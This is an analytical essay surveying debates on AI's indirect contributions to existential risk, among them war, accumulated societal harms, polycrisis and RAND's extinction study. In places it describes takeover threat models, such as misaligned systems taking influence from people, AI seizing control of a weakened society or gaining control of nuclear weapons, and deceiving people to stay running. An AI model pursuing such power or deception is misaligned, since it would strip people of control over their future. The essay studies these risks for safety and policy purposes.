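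They also say that they don't weigh AI's benefits or estimate its net effect, though they think AI could be very useful for planning and coordinating responses to existential dangers. The omission seriously limits what they show, because AI is a risk factor for a catastrophe only if its harms there outweigh its benefits. Their graph supports the claim that harmful routes exist without AGI, but it doesn't show whether current AI raises existential risk overall.

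Clarke and Whittlestone's paper at the same conference, *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), covers possible benefits as well as harms. They suggest that machine translation could help countries find common ground, and that AI could help design binding commitments to nuclear disarmament. They also list many ways AI could make war more likely, and don't claim to know which effects are larger.

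### What researchers thought in 2020

Earlier surveys had mostly asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes one from 2012 to 2014 in which technical AI researchers put the likelihood at around 7%, while people in more speculative fields put it at around 20%. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett instead asked what kind of catastrophe researchers expected if one happened.

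They sent their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option:

- A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several systems learn to seek influence and eventually take it from people.
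- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- A war that developments in AI made worse, and that would not have been catastrophic without them.
- Deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were between 15% and 18%, with 25% for "other". The median for the three scenarios about misaligned AI combined was 50%. That is more than the sum of their separate medians, which is possible because different people favoured different scenarios.

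Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the averages were similar. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one of them, and nearly two-thirds gave at least three of the options 10% or less. Confidence was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Of the survey's scenarios, war is the closest to indirect AI risk. If someone put the total risk from AI at 10% and gave war a 15% share, war would account for 1.5 percentage points, fifteen times Ord's estimate for nuclear war as a direct cause. But the survey covered only each scenario's share of the risk, not the total. It also had no separate scenarios for damage to public knowledge or to institutions, so anyone worried about those had to put them under "other".

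A more serious problem is that the survey defined a catastrophe due to AI as any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this included a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe AGI would have prevented if somebody had built one in time. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had meant to include such cases but agreed that the instructions were unclear, and one respondent remembered being unsure about them. Some of the probability that respondents assigned may therefore reflect the dangers of having too little AI. This makes the survey weak evidence about how much indirect risk there is, though it is still good evidence that specialists in 2020 no longer agreed on a standard picture of AI catastrophe.

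### What changed in practice

The clearest influence was on later research. The 2021 survey refers respondents to Dafoe's 2018 agenda for details of the war scenario. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* draws most of its points from Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use both the idea of structural risk and Ord's definition of a risk factor.

AI governance courses also taught these arguments. The AGI Safety Fundamentals programme made an audio version of Dafoe's agenda and included the section on international security in the fourth week of its governance course. Another governance course gave its students Dafoe's handbook chapter in autumn 2025.

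Their effect on organisations is harder to establish. Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018. GovAI says that the agenda "helped define and shape the nascent field", and that its own research on cooperative AI led to a $15 million foundation. This is GovAI's account of its own success, although the link to the foundation is specific. Its predecessors at Yale and Oxford date from 2016 and 2017, before the agenda came out, so the published arguments can't have started the work. Former staff have gone on to governments, think tanks and AI companies. Dafoe became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and an interviewer for 80,000 Hours introduced him as thinking that cooperative AI might be about as important as aligned AI. These careers don't show what any company did differently as a result.

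Career advice broadened too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for social scientists and historians to join the field. Dafoe's 2020 essay guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than its written findings, such as training experts and earning the trust of decision-makers. A long 2020 interview with Ben Garfinkel by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, covered political instability and the lock-in of bad institutions before misaligned AI. The organisation also has a separate profile of great-power conflict as a problem. Both fit the wider view, but neither shows that Dafoe's work caused the change. Brian Tse was already giving talks on great-power conflict in 2018, and Dafoe's agenda thanks him for his help, so Tse and Dafoe may have influenced each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also counted nearly 20 national AI plans by February 2019, and this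 government interest would have drawn political scientists to the subject anyway.

A wider range of people came to count as working on existential risk from AI in the same period. The 2021 survey included staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy think tank, alongside researchers at MIRI. A commenter on Adamczewski's summary suggested that people who feared misuse had been around since at least 2010, and that the community had let more of them in. Some people also seem to have changed their minds, since 69% of respondents gave the single hostile system a lower probability than they had in their first year in the field. The survey didn't cover their reasons, but some may have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first.

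### The framing in 2025 and 2026

Some people who consider takeover by far the largest danger have since begun to list other risks too. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) name war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in as sources of risk, along with loss of control and misuse by rogue actors. Listing these dangers does not mean ranking them highly, and MIRI's other writing still gives takeover as the main reason to stop AI development.

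General accounts of AI risk now commonly cover indirect effects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats systemic risks, such as the erosion of shared knowledge and the concentration of power, as a separate category from misuse and misalignment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a chapter on direct and indirect AI risk, and a shorter section on how a catastrophe becomes an existential one.

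Other recent work is about how the risks combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives an example in which an AI race worsens relations between states, and an authoritarian regime then uses AI in a cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons. Rivalry, misuse and vulnerable military systems all contribute, so it would be misleading to list such a catastrophe under a single cause.

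*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the wider list of risks to argue against a race to build AGI. It claims that AI brings several credible and independent catastrophic risks, including preventive war, misuse of aligned AGI and the accumulation of smaller harms. Aligning AI with its makers' goals might help with these but wouldn't be enough, because they don't depend on misalignment. A country that neglects other precautions in the race could therefore solve alignment and still cause a disaster.

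How much the other risks should change AI strategy depends on how large they are relative to the risk from misaligned AI. Suppose misaligned AI is one of five independent risks of 5% each. The chance that at least one occurs is about 23%, and solving alignment lowers it only to about 19%. Now suppose that misaligned AI poses a 50% risk and the other four pose 1% each. Solving alignment then cuts the total from about 52% to about 4%. Someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that misaligned AI is by far the largest danger could accept that all the other risks are real and still devote nearly all their effort to preventing a takeover.

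## The view that many smaller AI harms could add up to a catastrophe

Listing risks separately leaves out how they might make one another worse. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a long series of harms from AI could destroy civilisation, though none would be an existential threat on its own.

Many of these harms are familiar, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and lost jobs. People who study them have often been at odds with people who fear extinction. In a 2023 CNN interview, Geoffrey Hinton said that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from his, and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate the two kinds of concern, because everyday harms might eventually add up to an existential catastrophe.

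### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh's 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies* contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. The decisive hypothesis is that the risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a superintelligence with the wrong goals. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb a shock and carry on, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

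Damage also spreads differently in the two cases. A superintelligence could reach almost every system people depend on, and each resource it gained would make it harder to stop. On the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems each disturb one part of society, and the damage spreads only to connected parts. Society may partly recover along the way. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

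### How small harms could lead to collapse

Kasirzadeh takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. It has five steps:

1. Disturbance. An AI system does limited damage. For example, automation puts many office workers in one region out of work.
2. Spread. The damage passes between the economy, politics and the military. The unemployed workers might lose faith in their government, which might then take a harder line abroad to win back support.
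3. Amplification. Some effects feed on themselves. A government that steps up surveillance provokes resistance, answers it with more surveillance, and weakens democratic institutions each time. Errors can grow in a similar way. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, describes how one model's biased output can become the input for others, and how a failure could run through a food system that relies on AI for irrigation, pest control and logistics.
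4. Threshold. Society loses so much of its ability to correct itself that new disruptions mostly make matters worse.
5. Trigger. A shock that a healthier society would have survived brings about the collapse.

Whether smaller harms add up to a catastrophe depends largely on how fast society repairs the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can absorb any shock of up to 50 units. Each year, AI harms remove 3 units of this capacity and repairs restore 2. After 25 years, the society can absorb only 25 units. A shock of 30 units would then destroy it, though it would have survived the same shock at the start. If repairs restored 3 units a year, the capacity would stay at 50 and the harms would not accumulate.

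Kasirzadeh also expects the ability to make repairs to decline as the damage builds up. Suppose that repairs restore 4% of the remaining capacity each year, which is 2 units at first and less later on:

Yearly change in capacity = 0.04 × capacity − 3

Capacity now falls to 25 units in about 18 years instead of 25, although the harms are no worse.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

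By 2040 in this scenario, AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and dictatorships monitor their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technology and rival digital currencies.

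Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to work together to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

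A thought experiment like this can show that the hypothesis is coherent and help identify connections for researchers to study, such as the effect of public distrust on recovery from a blackout. It can't show that the sequence is likely. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less probable, since more things have to happen. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one, but this is not evidence that they are equally likely.

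The scenario is also an imperfect example of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh says that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, points out that the account still relies heavily on cyberattackers and other malicious people. A better example would start with a routine failure, such as a regional power cut that engineers would normally repair within a day.

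### Contributing to a catastrophe and constituting one

A risk factor in Ord's sense raises the chance of another specific catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. On the accumulative hypothesis, the final shock matters much less, because a sufficiently weak society might succumb to a pandemic, a failed harvest or a financial crash.

This general weakness can still be measured as a contribution to existential risk. Suppose that ten kinds of shock each have a 10% chance of happening this century, and that a resilient society would fail to recover from one in a thousand of them. Together, the shocks add about 0.1 percentage points to existential risk. If accumulated AI harms raise the failure rate to one in a hundred, the shocks add about one percentage point, even though none of them has become more likely.

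Ord's idea fits less well when the accumulated damage is itself the catastrophe, rather than only contributing to one as in the example of the ten shocks. Suppose a long series of AI harms leaves a few people in permanent control of a miserable world. Humanity would then have lost its potential without any final shock.

Kasirzadeh quotes a remark by Ord that seems to exclude catastrophes made up of many smaller harms. Ord takes a catastrophe to be a "single decisive event", not a series of events that are bad only when added together, and adds that an existential catastrophe must be the moment at which humanity failed. On a strict reading, a slow decline with no such moment would not count, however badly it ended.

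Part of this disagreement is about words. Kasirzadeh's definition ends with a triggering event. Ord could call that event the decisive moment and the decades of damage before it the cause. Ord also recognises that some dangers build up slowly, and describes climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices. But the choice of words can affect what people study. Researchers who look for a decisive moment may concentrate on the final shock and overlook the years when society could still have recovered its strength.

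*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a related argument that doesn't require a collapse. As AI systems take over more work in the economy, culture and government, people lose influence over all three, and institutions gradually stop serving human interests. The economy and the state might run efficiently throughout. If the change were permanent, it would clearly be a catastrophe made up of many small steps.

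### The polycrisis argument

A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) describes one in which interacting AI harms "cause or constitute" an existential catastrophe.

The paper appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in May 2025. Bales assumes that, at least at first, no single government or company dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent tries to acquire unlimited resources. Most arguments that AI could take over start from the premise that at least one of these assumptions is false.

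Bales then makes three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms will interact, and the result will be bad enough to be existential. For two harms, A and B, the claim about interaction is:

Harm from A and B together > harm from A alone + harm from B alone

Bales's main reason for expecting this is that some harms would reduce society's ability to deal with others. There are four ways this could happen:

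- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that inequality makes more people compete for elite positions. Those who fail may try to overthrow the system, with support from a resentful public.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and attention. At the worst points of the Covid pandemic, the UK's health system had little capacity left for anything else.
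- Wealthy people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to fix problems would have less reason to do so.
- Disinformation and rapid change could make it harder to agree on what the problems are.

The resulting polycrisis could become existential in three ways. A small group could use surveillance and autonomous weapons to gain extreme power and keep it. Competition could push companies and governments to hand over decisions to AI until no person was in charge. Or AI systems could seize control of a society too weak to resist. An AI system could be less capable and less inclined to seek power and still attempt a takeover if powerful people had already delegated most decisions to it. People who mainly fear a takeover therefore have a reason to take accumulated harm seriously, because it increases that risk.

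Bales aims only to show that the danger is plausible enough to investigate, and compares the exercise to NASA engineers working out how a space mission could fail. The argument is good enough for that, but it can't support any particular probability. Bales focuses on what could go wrong and mostly sets aside benefits, such as better cyber defence. Harms can also offset one another. For instance, Bales notes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

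Present harms are also much smaller than an existential catastrophe. One of Bales's examples is the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Attacks like that would have to become far more damaging, or interact very strongly with other harms, to threaten civilisation.

### Whether the thresholds are specified

Kasirzadeh does not specify a threshold and leaves the question to other work. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because if a society survives a shock, a supporter can always say it had not yet reached the threshold. In response to a similar complaint, Kasirzadeh argues that the model's complexity is an advantage, because real societies are complex and need detailed monitoring. That is a good reason to collect data, but it doesn't show that this model is correct.

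A better reply is that a threshold can exist before anyone knows where it is. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) derives one from a formal model of how a capacity to adapt grows and shrinks. In the model, relying on AI slows the growth of this capacity when it replaces exploration. A high capacity can sustain itself as long as AI use stays below a critical level, but if capacity drops below a certain minimum, it keeps falling towards zero. Current performance gives little warning of this, because a system can still do well at familiar tasks after losing much of its ability to cope with change.

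The invented society with 4% repairs has the same kind of threshold at a capacity of 75, where repairs exactly match the yearly damage of 3 units. Above 75 the society grows stronger despite the harms, and below 75 it declines. To find such a point for a real society, researchers would have to measure its capacity, the damage and the rate of repair. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations and early-warning signals but doesn't supply these measurements. One useful warning sign would be societies taking longer and longer to recover from shocks of similar size.

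An unknown threshold also makes it hard to decide when to be cautious. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses this in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary that builds on Kasirzadeh's distinction. Each new AI system brings a clear benefit and adds very little risk, so a regulator who considers systems one at a time may approve them all, even though the same regulator might have refused the whole set at once. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) finds a similar difficulty in everyday use of AI, where harm can build up through repetition without any single event clearly breaking a rule.

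### Why societies might not adapt

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises both Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing feedback that makes the danger worse but leaving out feedback that would reduce it. People usually respond when a technology harms them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects resistance to grow as AI spreads and to differ between countries. The European Union's welfare systems, for example, might absorb job losses better than the American economy would.

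This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but it is somewhat unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and includes riots in the 2040 scenario. The objection also doesn't show that resistance would make society safer. Jedlička thinks resistance could lead to revolution or violent conflict, which might be the sort of shock that a fragile society can't survive. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often corrected themselves, but this doesn't guarantee that they would do so when facing AI systems more capable than people.

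Vredenburgh's comparison with banking better explains why societies might fail to adapt. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures caused little alarm and did not lead to stricter rules. The system seemed robust until reserves were too low everywhere. AI harms could accumulate in the same way if each institution could make up for the failures of others until all of them were weak.

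But the comparison also shows societies adapting. The financial system survived the 2008 crisis, and central banks now use stress tests to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh would like similar tests of society's vulnerability to AI. For the accumulative hypothesis to hold, the hidden weakness has to grow so large that society can't recover from the first crisis that clearly reveals it. Bales's four mechanisms make this more plausible, since they would slow the response even to visible problems. How well institutions learn from crises is an empirical question.

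### What would make the collapse permanent

One objection to this view is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can quickly become global, as happened with Covid. Covid shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it is weak evidence about whether the damage would last. Societies recovered from the pandemic, and international connections helped, for instance by letting vaccines developed in one country reach others.

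The best version of Kasirzadeh's reply is that a global collapse would leave nobody outside it to help. When earlier civilisations fell, people elsewhere kept their knowledge, tools and trade. Without that support, recovery would certainly be slower, but it would still be possible, because survivors would have books, machines and the knowledge that an industrial society can exist. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and recover, and finds that the share of technology that survives a collapse has a negligible effect on the outcomes. This is only a model, but it doesn't support the idea that losing technology would by itself prevent recovery.

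Bales better explains why a catastrophe could be permanent, because in that account something actively prevents recovery. A dictatorship with AI surveillance and autonomous soldiers could stop people from organising against it. Companies and governments that had handed over decisions to AI might be unable to take them back without losing to competitors that hadn't. In both cases, society keeps functioning in a bad state. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore more convincing about how humanity could become trapped than about how civilisation could collapse and never recover.

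Even a society trapped in a bad state might eventually escape it, since dictators die and their successors quarrel. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says AI could cause serious and widespread harm, including concentrated power and the erosion of democracy. It describes these dangers as more important than a takeover but unlikely to be existential. Someone can agree with that and still accept most of Kasirzadeh's mechanism if they think people would eventually recover.

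## The view that AI's indirect effects are small or reduce risk overall

Some sceptics think much of AI's supposed indirect existential risk disappears once humanity's ability to recover from catastrophes is taken into account. If humanity would almost certainly recover from a nuclear war, for example, AI could double the chance of one and barely change existential risk. Other sceptics expect AI to spread slowly enough for societies to adjust, or think it will prevent more catastrophes than it makes more likely.

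### RAND's study of human extinction

RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. In it, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single convincing scenario would have disproved the hypothesis.

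In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team set aside whether AI would ever try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They took three dangers that people often consider existential and worked out what it would take for each to leave no survivors.

They judged that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction, even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. People are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all. Even if the warheads were aimed at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland with radiation.

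Pathogens were harder to dismiss. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether they were a likely extinction risk and did not rule them out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would then have to find and kill them.

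Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, could leave nowhere fit for people to live. The team called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

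In all three cases, an AI system would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary machinery, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and a way to keep running after its human maintainers died. Vermeer and colleagues found extinction implausible unless somebody was deliberately trying to cause it. This matters for indirect risk because most indirect scenarios involve frightened governments and careless companies, which don't want everyone to die.

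A *Lancet* commission on threats to health reached a slightly more worried conclusion in October 2026. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that the commission judged two of its 17 threats to have "extinction potential" this century, though with a low probability. One was nuclear war followed by famine, and the other was malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. This is compatible with RAND's finding, because a catastrophe that would probably leave survivors could still kill everyone.

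The commission relied on forecasts because there are no past human extinctions to learn from. Anderson (2026) explains in *Is The World Ending?* that the forecasts came from a 2022 tournament with 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, and 80 subject experts. The superforecasters gave AI-driven extinction by 2100 a 0.4% chance, and the AI specialists gave it 3%. Both figures predate most of the recent progress in AI, so they are weak evidence about the risk today.

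### Extinction and unrecoverable collapse

Vermeer's team deliberately left out collapses from which survivors never recover. Including them gives:

Existential risk from nuclear war = Pr(war) × [Pr(extinction | war) + Pr(unrecoverable collapse | war)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a large nuclear war this century is 20% and AI raises it to 30%. If one such war in 10,000 would cause extinction and none would cause permanent collapse, AI adds 0.001 percentage points of existential risk. If, in addition, one in a hundred would cause permanent collapse, AI adds about 0.1 points, a hundred times as much. Some analysts think extinction is far less likely than one in 10,000, but using a lower figure would hardly change the second result.

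The RAND report itself gives a reason to take collapse seriously. It says a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the first one.

How bad a nuclear war would be depends largely on how much soot burning cities send into the upper atmosphere. The soot could block sunlight for years and cause crops to fail, an effect known as nuclear winter. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. In 2019, Reisner and colleagues had predicted less soot and milder effects. Even under the worst of these estimates, close to 3 billion people could survive, about as many as were alive in 1960. Extinction therefore seems unlikely, but a famine on that scale could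 easily destroy governments, trade and industry.

Some specialists still take extinction seriously. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) introduces an interview with Brian Toon and Alan Robock, whose book *Earth in Flames* (2025) compares possible human extinction from nuclear war with the end of the dinosaurs. In *Nuclear War Is Unlikely To Cause Human Extinction*, Ladish (2023) argues that Robock's climate model probably overstates the danger and that some people would survive even the most severe nuclear winter. After a reader pointed out that arsenals might grow, Ladish agreed to limit the claim to current arsenals. The world had more than 70,000 warheads at the Cold War peak. Competition over AI could make a war more destructive as well as more likely if it led states to rebuild their arsenals.

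Much less is known about recovery. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* argues that the long-term effects depend on how the food system adapts. Farmers could move hardy crops to places still warm enough to grow them, and people could grow seaweed or produce protein from microbes in industrial tanks. But nobody has yet tested such methods in pilot-scale field trials under simulated nuclear-winter conditions. The US National Academies published a major study of nuclear war's environmental effects in 2025, but it did not cover radioactive fallout. A UN-appointed scientific panel is due to report in 2027.

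Public arguments about AI often don't distinguish extinction from collapse. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who give a probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Someone can therefore give a low probability of extinction and a high probability of doom in the broader sense without contradiction.

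*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, makes a similar complaint about loss of control. It argues that an AI system could take power without killing most people, and then have as long as it liked to kill the rest. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, to surrender. A commenter replied that RAND had chosen a narrow question on purpose. That is a fair defence of the study, but it also means the study can't settle how large existential risk from AI is.

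### Whether AI makes the disaster more likely

RAND also judged the ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons by whether they could end in extinction, so it did not estimate how much AI raises the chance of war, which is the question that matters most for indirect risk. The study considered three routes: a government could give AI a role in its launch decisions, false information could convince leaders that they had to strike, or an AI system could gain unauthorised control of the weapons.

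Other work at RAND addressed that subject more directly. Edward Geist, a nuclear security specialist there, argued that AI can make catastrophic war more likely without killing anyone itself (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2018). RAND's research as a whole therefore supports the claim that a nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, but not the claim that AI leaves the chance of war unchanged.

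The argument from small risks is also much weaker for larger dangers such as engineered pandemics, whose existential risk Ord puts at one in 30. If AI raised that risk by a fifth, the increase would be about 0.7 percentage points, nearly seven times Ord's entire estimate for the direct existential risk from nuclear war. RAND's study left the pathogen case open, so it gives little reason to treat that danger as negligible.

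The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) states that AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". If so, a small effect through nuclear war would not mean that AI's total effect is small.

### Slow adoption and institutions that adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect limited effects for a different reason. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed society. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

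Their prediction depends on the difference between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to change how they work. In Narayanan's example of programming, language models were the invention, and code editors that use them are products. Early adopters make simple apps with these tools, and software might later be tailored to each person. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to test it, retrain staff and decide who is liable for mistakes before using it. In fields where errors can kill, Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do.

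If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, societies will have time to learn from early accidents. An accident in one hospital, for example, can lead to rules that protect patients in others. They therefore favour building resilience over drastic measures to prevent superintelligence. Such measures could do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A course at Aalborg University uses their essay to discuss Denmark's options. The country could mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is normal, but might need new institutions if it isn't.

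Nuclear command is a good example of a field where adoption should be slow. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives two technical reasons for governments to keep AI out of launch decisions. An enemy could manipulate the data a system receives, and there is no data from past nuclear wars to train one on. These reasons make the first of RAND's three routes to nuclear use less likely. They do much less to reduce the risk from false information reaching human leaders, or from AI helping a navy find its rival's submarines.

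Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position. In May 2025, they argued that AGI is "not a milestone", because no threshold of capability would lead to sudden effects. Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) advertised a January 2026 public conversation with Kapoor about the same thesis. AI has become much more capable since the essay came out. This doesn't refute a claim about adoption, but it makes the claim more important, because misjudging how fast people will adopt a technology has worse consequences when the technology can do more.

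In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens concedes that the pair are probably closer to right than wrong about how much the labour market will have changed by 2035, but argues that slow early effects don't show that AI will stay like earlier technologies. Unlike electricity, AI can speed up research into improving itself. Adoption could then accelerate as systems became able to do the testing, training and reorganisation that now hold it back.

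A more serious problem for this argument is that some dangers need very few adopters. AI might take decades to change most hospitals and law firms, but a single navy that learned to track submarines with AI could frighten a nuclear rival. Even a rumour that it had done so might be enough. A 2018 RAND paper argued that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do. Terrorists and criminals can also skip the safety checks that slow adoption in hospitals.

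Normal technologies can also be risk factors. The railways that may have helped start the First World War had spread over decades, and governments understood them well. Slow change gives institutions a chance to adapt, but they still have to notice the danger and agree on a response.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is compatible with regulating AI. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms, such as misinformation and deepfakes. Someone who shares their doubts about superintelligence could still want strict limits on AI in military targeting or biological design. If a sudden takeover is unlikely, indirect effects could make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

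### AI as a security factor

AI might also make other catastrophes less likely, for instance by detecting disease outbreaks early. Software can compare hospital records or genetic material in sewage with the usual pattern, and alert officials to anything unfamiliar. Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, an outbreak found 12 days earlier is an eighth of the size. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance partly because it would lower the risk of extinction whether or not AI was the cause.

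AI could help with arms control in a similar way. Inspectors could use it to search satellite images for undeclared missile sites, and states that expected to catch cheating might agree to deeper cuts to their arsenals. Better forecasts could help leaders recognise that a rival's troop movements were only an exercise. Programmers could use AI to find flaws in the software that runs power grids and hospitals, and fix them before attackers exploited them.

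These are good reasons to expect some benefit, but they don't show how much existential risk would fall. Even if a trial proved that AI detects outbreaks earlier, governments would still have to act on the warning, and the outbreaks in the trial would probably be ones that humanity would survive anyway. The 2018 RAND paper allowed that AI could either stabilise or destabilise nuclear affairs by 2040.

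The same AI ability can both reduce and raise risk. Software that counts missile launchers for a treaty may also help an air force destroy them. A treaty can partly separate the two uses, because inspectors need to know how many launchers a state has, while an attacker needs to know where each one is at a particular moment. States could therefore share occasional counts and agree not to track one another's submarines continuously. The agreement on tracking would be hard to enforce, since a navy could hide its tracking programme.

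### Why benefits may not cancel harms

An AI system could prevent one catastrophe but still raise the total risk by making another slightly more likely. Ord estimates the existential risk this century at about 0.01% from natural pandemics and 3.3% from engineered ones. If AI eliminated the natural risk but increased the engineered risk by 1% in relative terms, it would remove 0.01 percentage points of risk and add about 0.03. Counting the diseases that AI helped to control would therefore not show whether it reduced the total risk.

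AI's benefits can also be shared unevenly, in a way that raises the overall risk. Suppose two nuclear states each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of launching by mistake. One buys AI that halves its false alarms, and with them its chance of a mistaken launch. The other can't afford a good system and, now afraid of its better-equipped rival, puts its missiles on higher alert, which doubles its chance of a mistaken launch. The combined risk rises from about 2 in 1,000 to 2.5 in 1,000. The richer state might therefore benefit from giving its rival a better warning system.

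Timing matters because a defence can't undo a catastrophe that has already happened. Suppose AI lets people design much deadlier pathogens, and this adds 0.2 percentage points of existential risk each year until AI also delivers vaccines and detection good enough to stop them. If the defences arrive five years after the pathogens, the delay adds about one percentage point of risk, but if they arrive first, there is no added risk. A simple list of AI's good and bad uses would not show this difference, because the technologies are the same in both cases.

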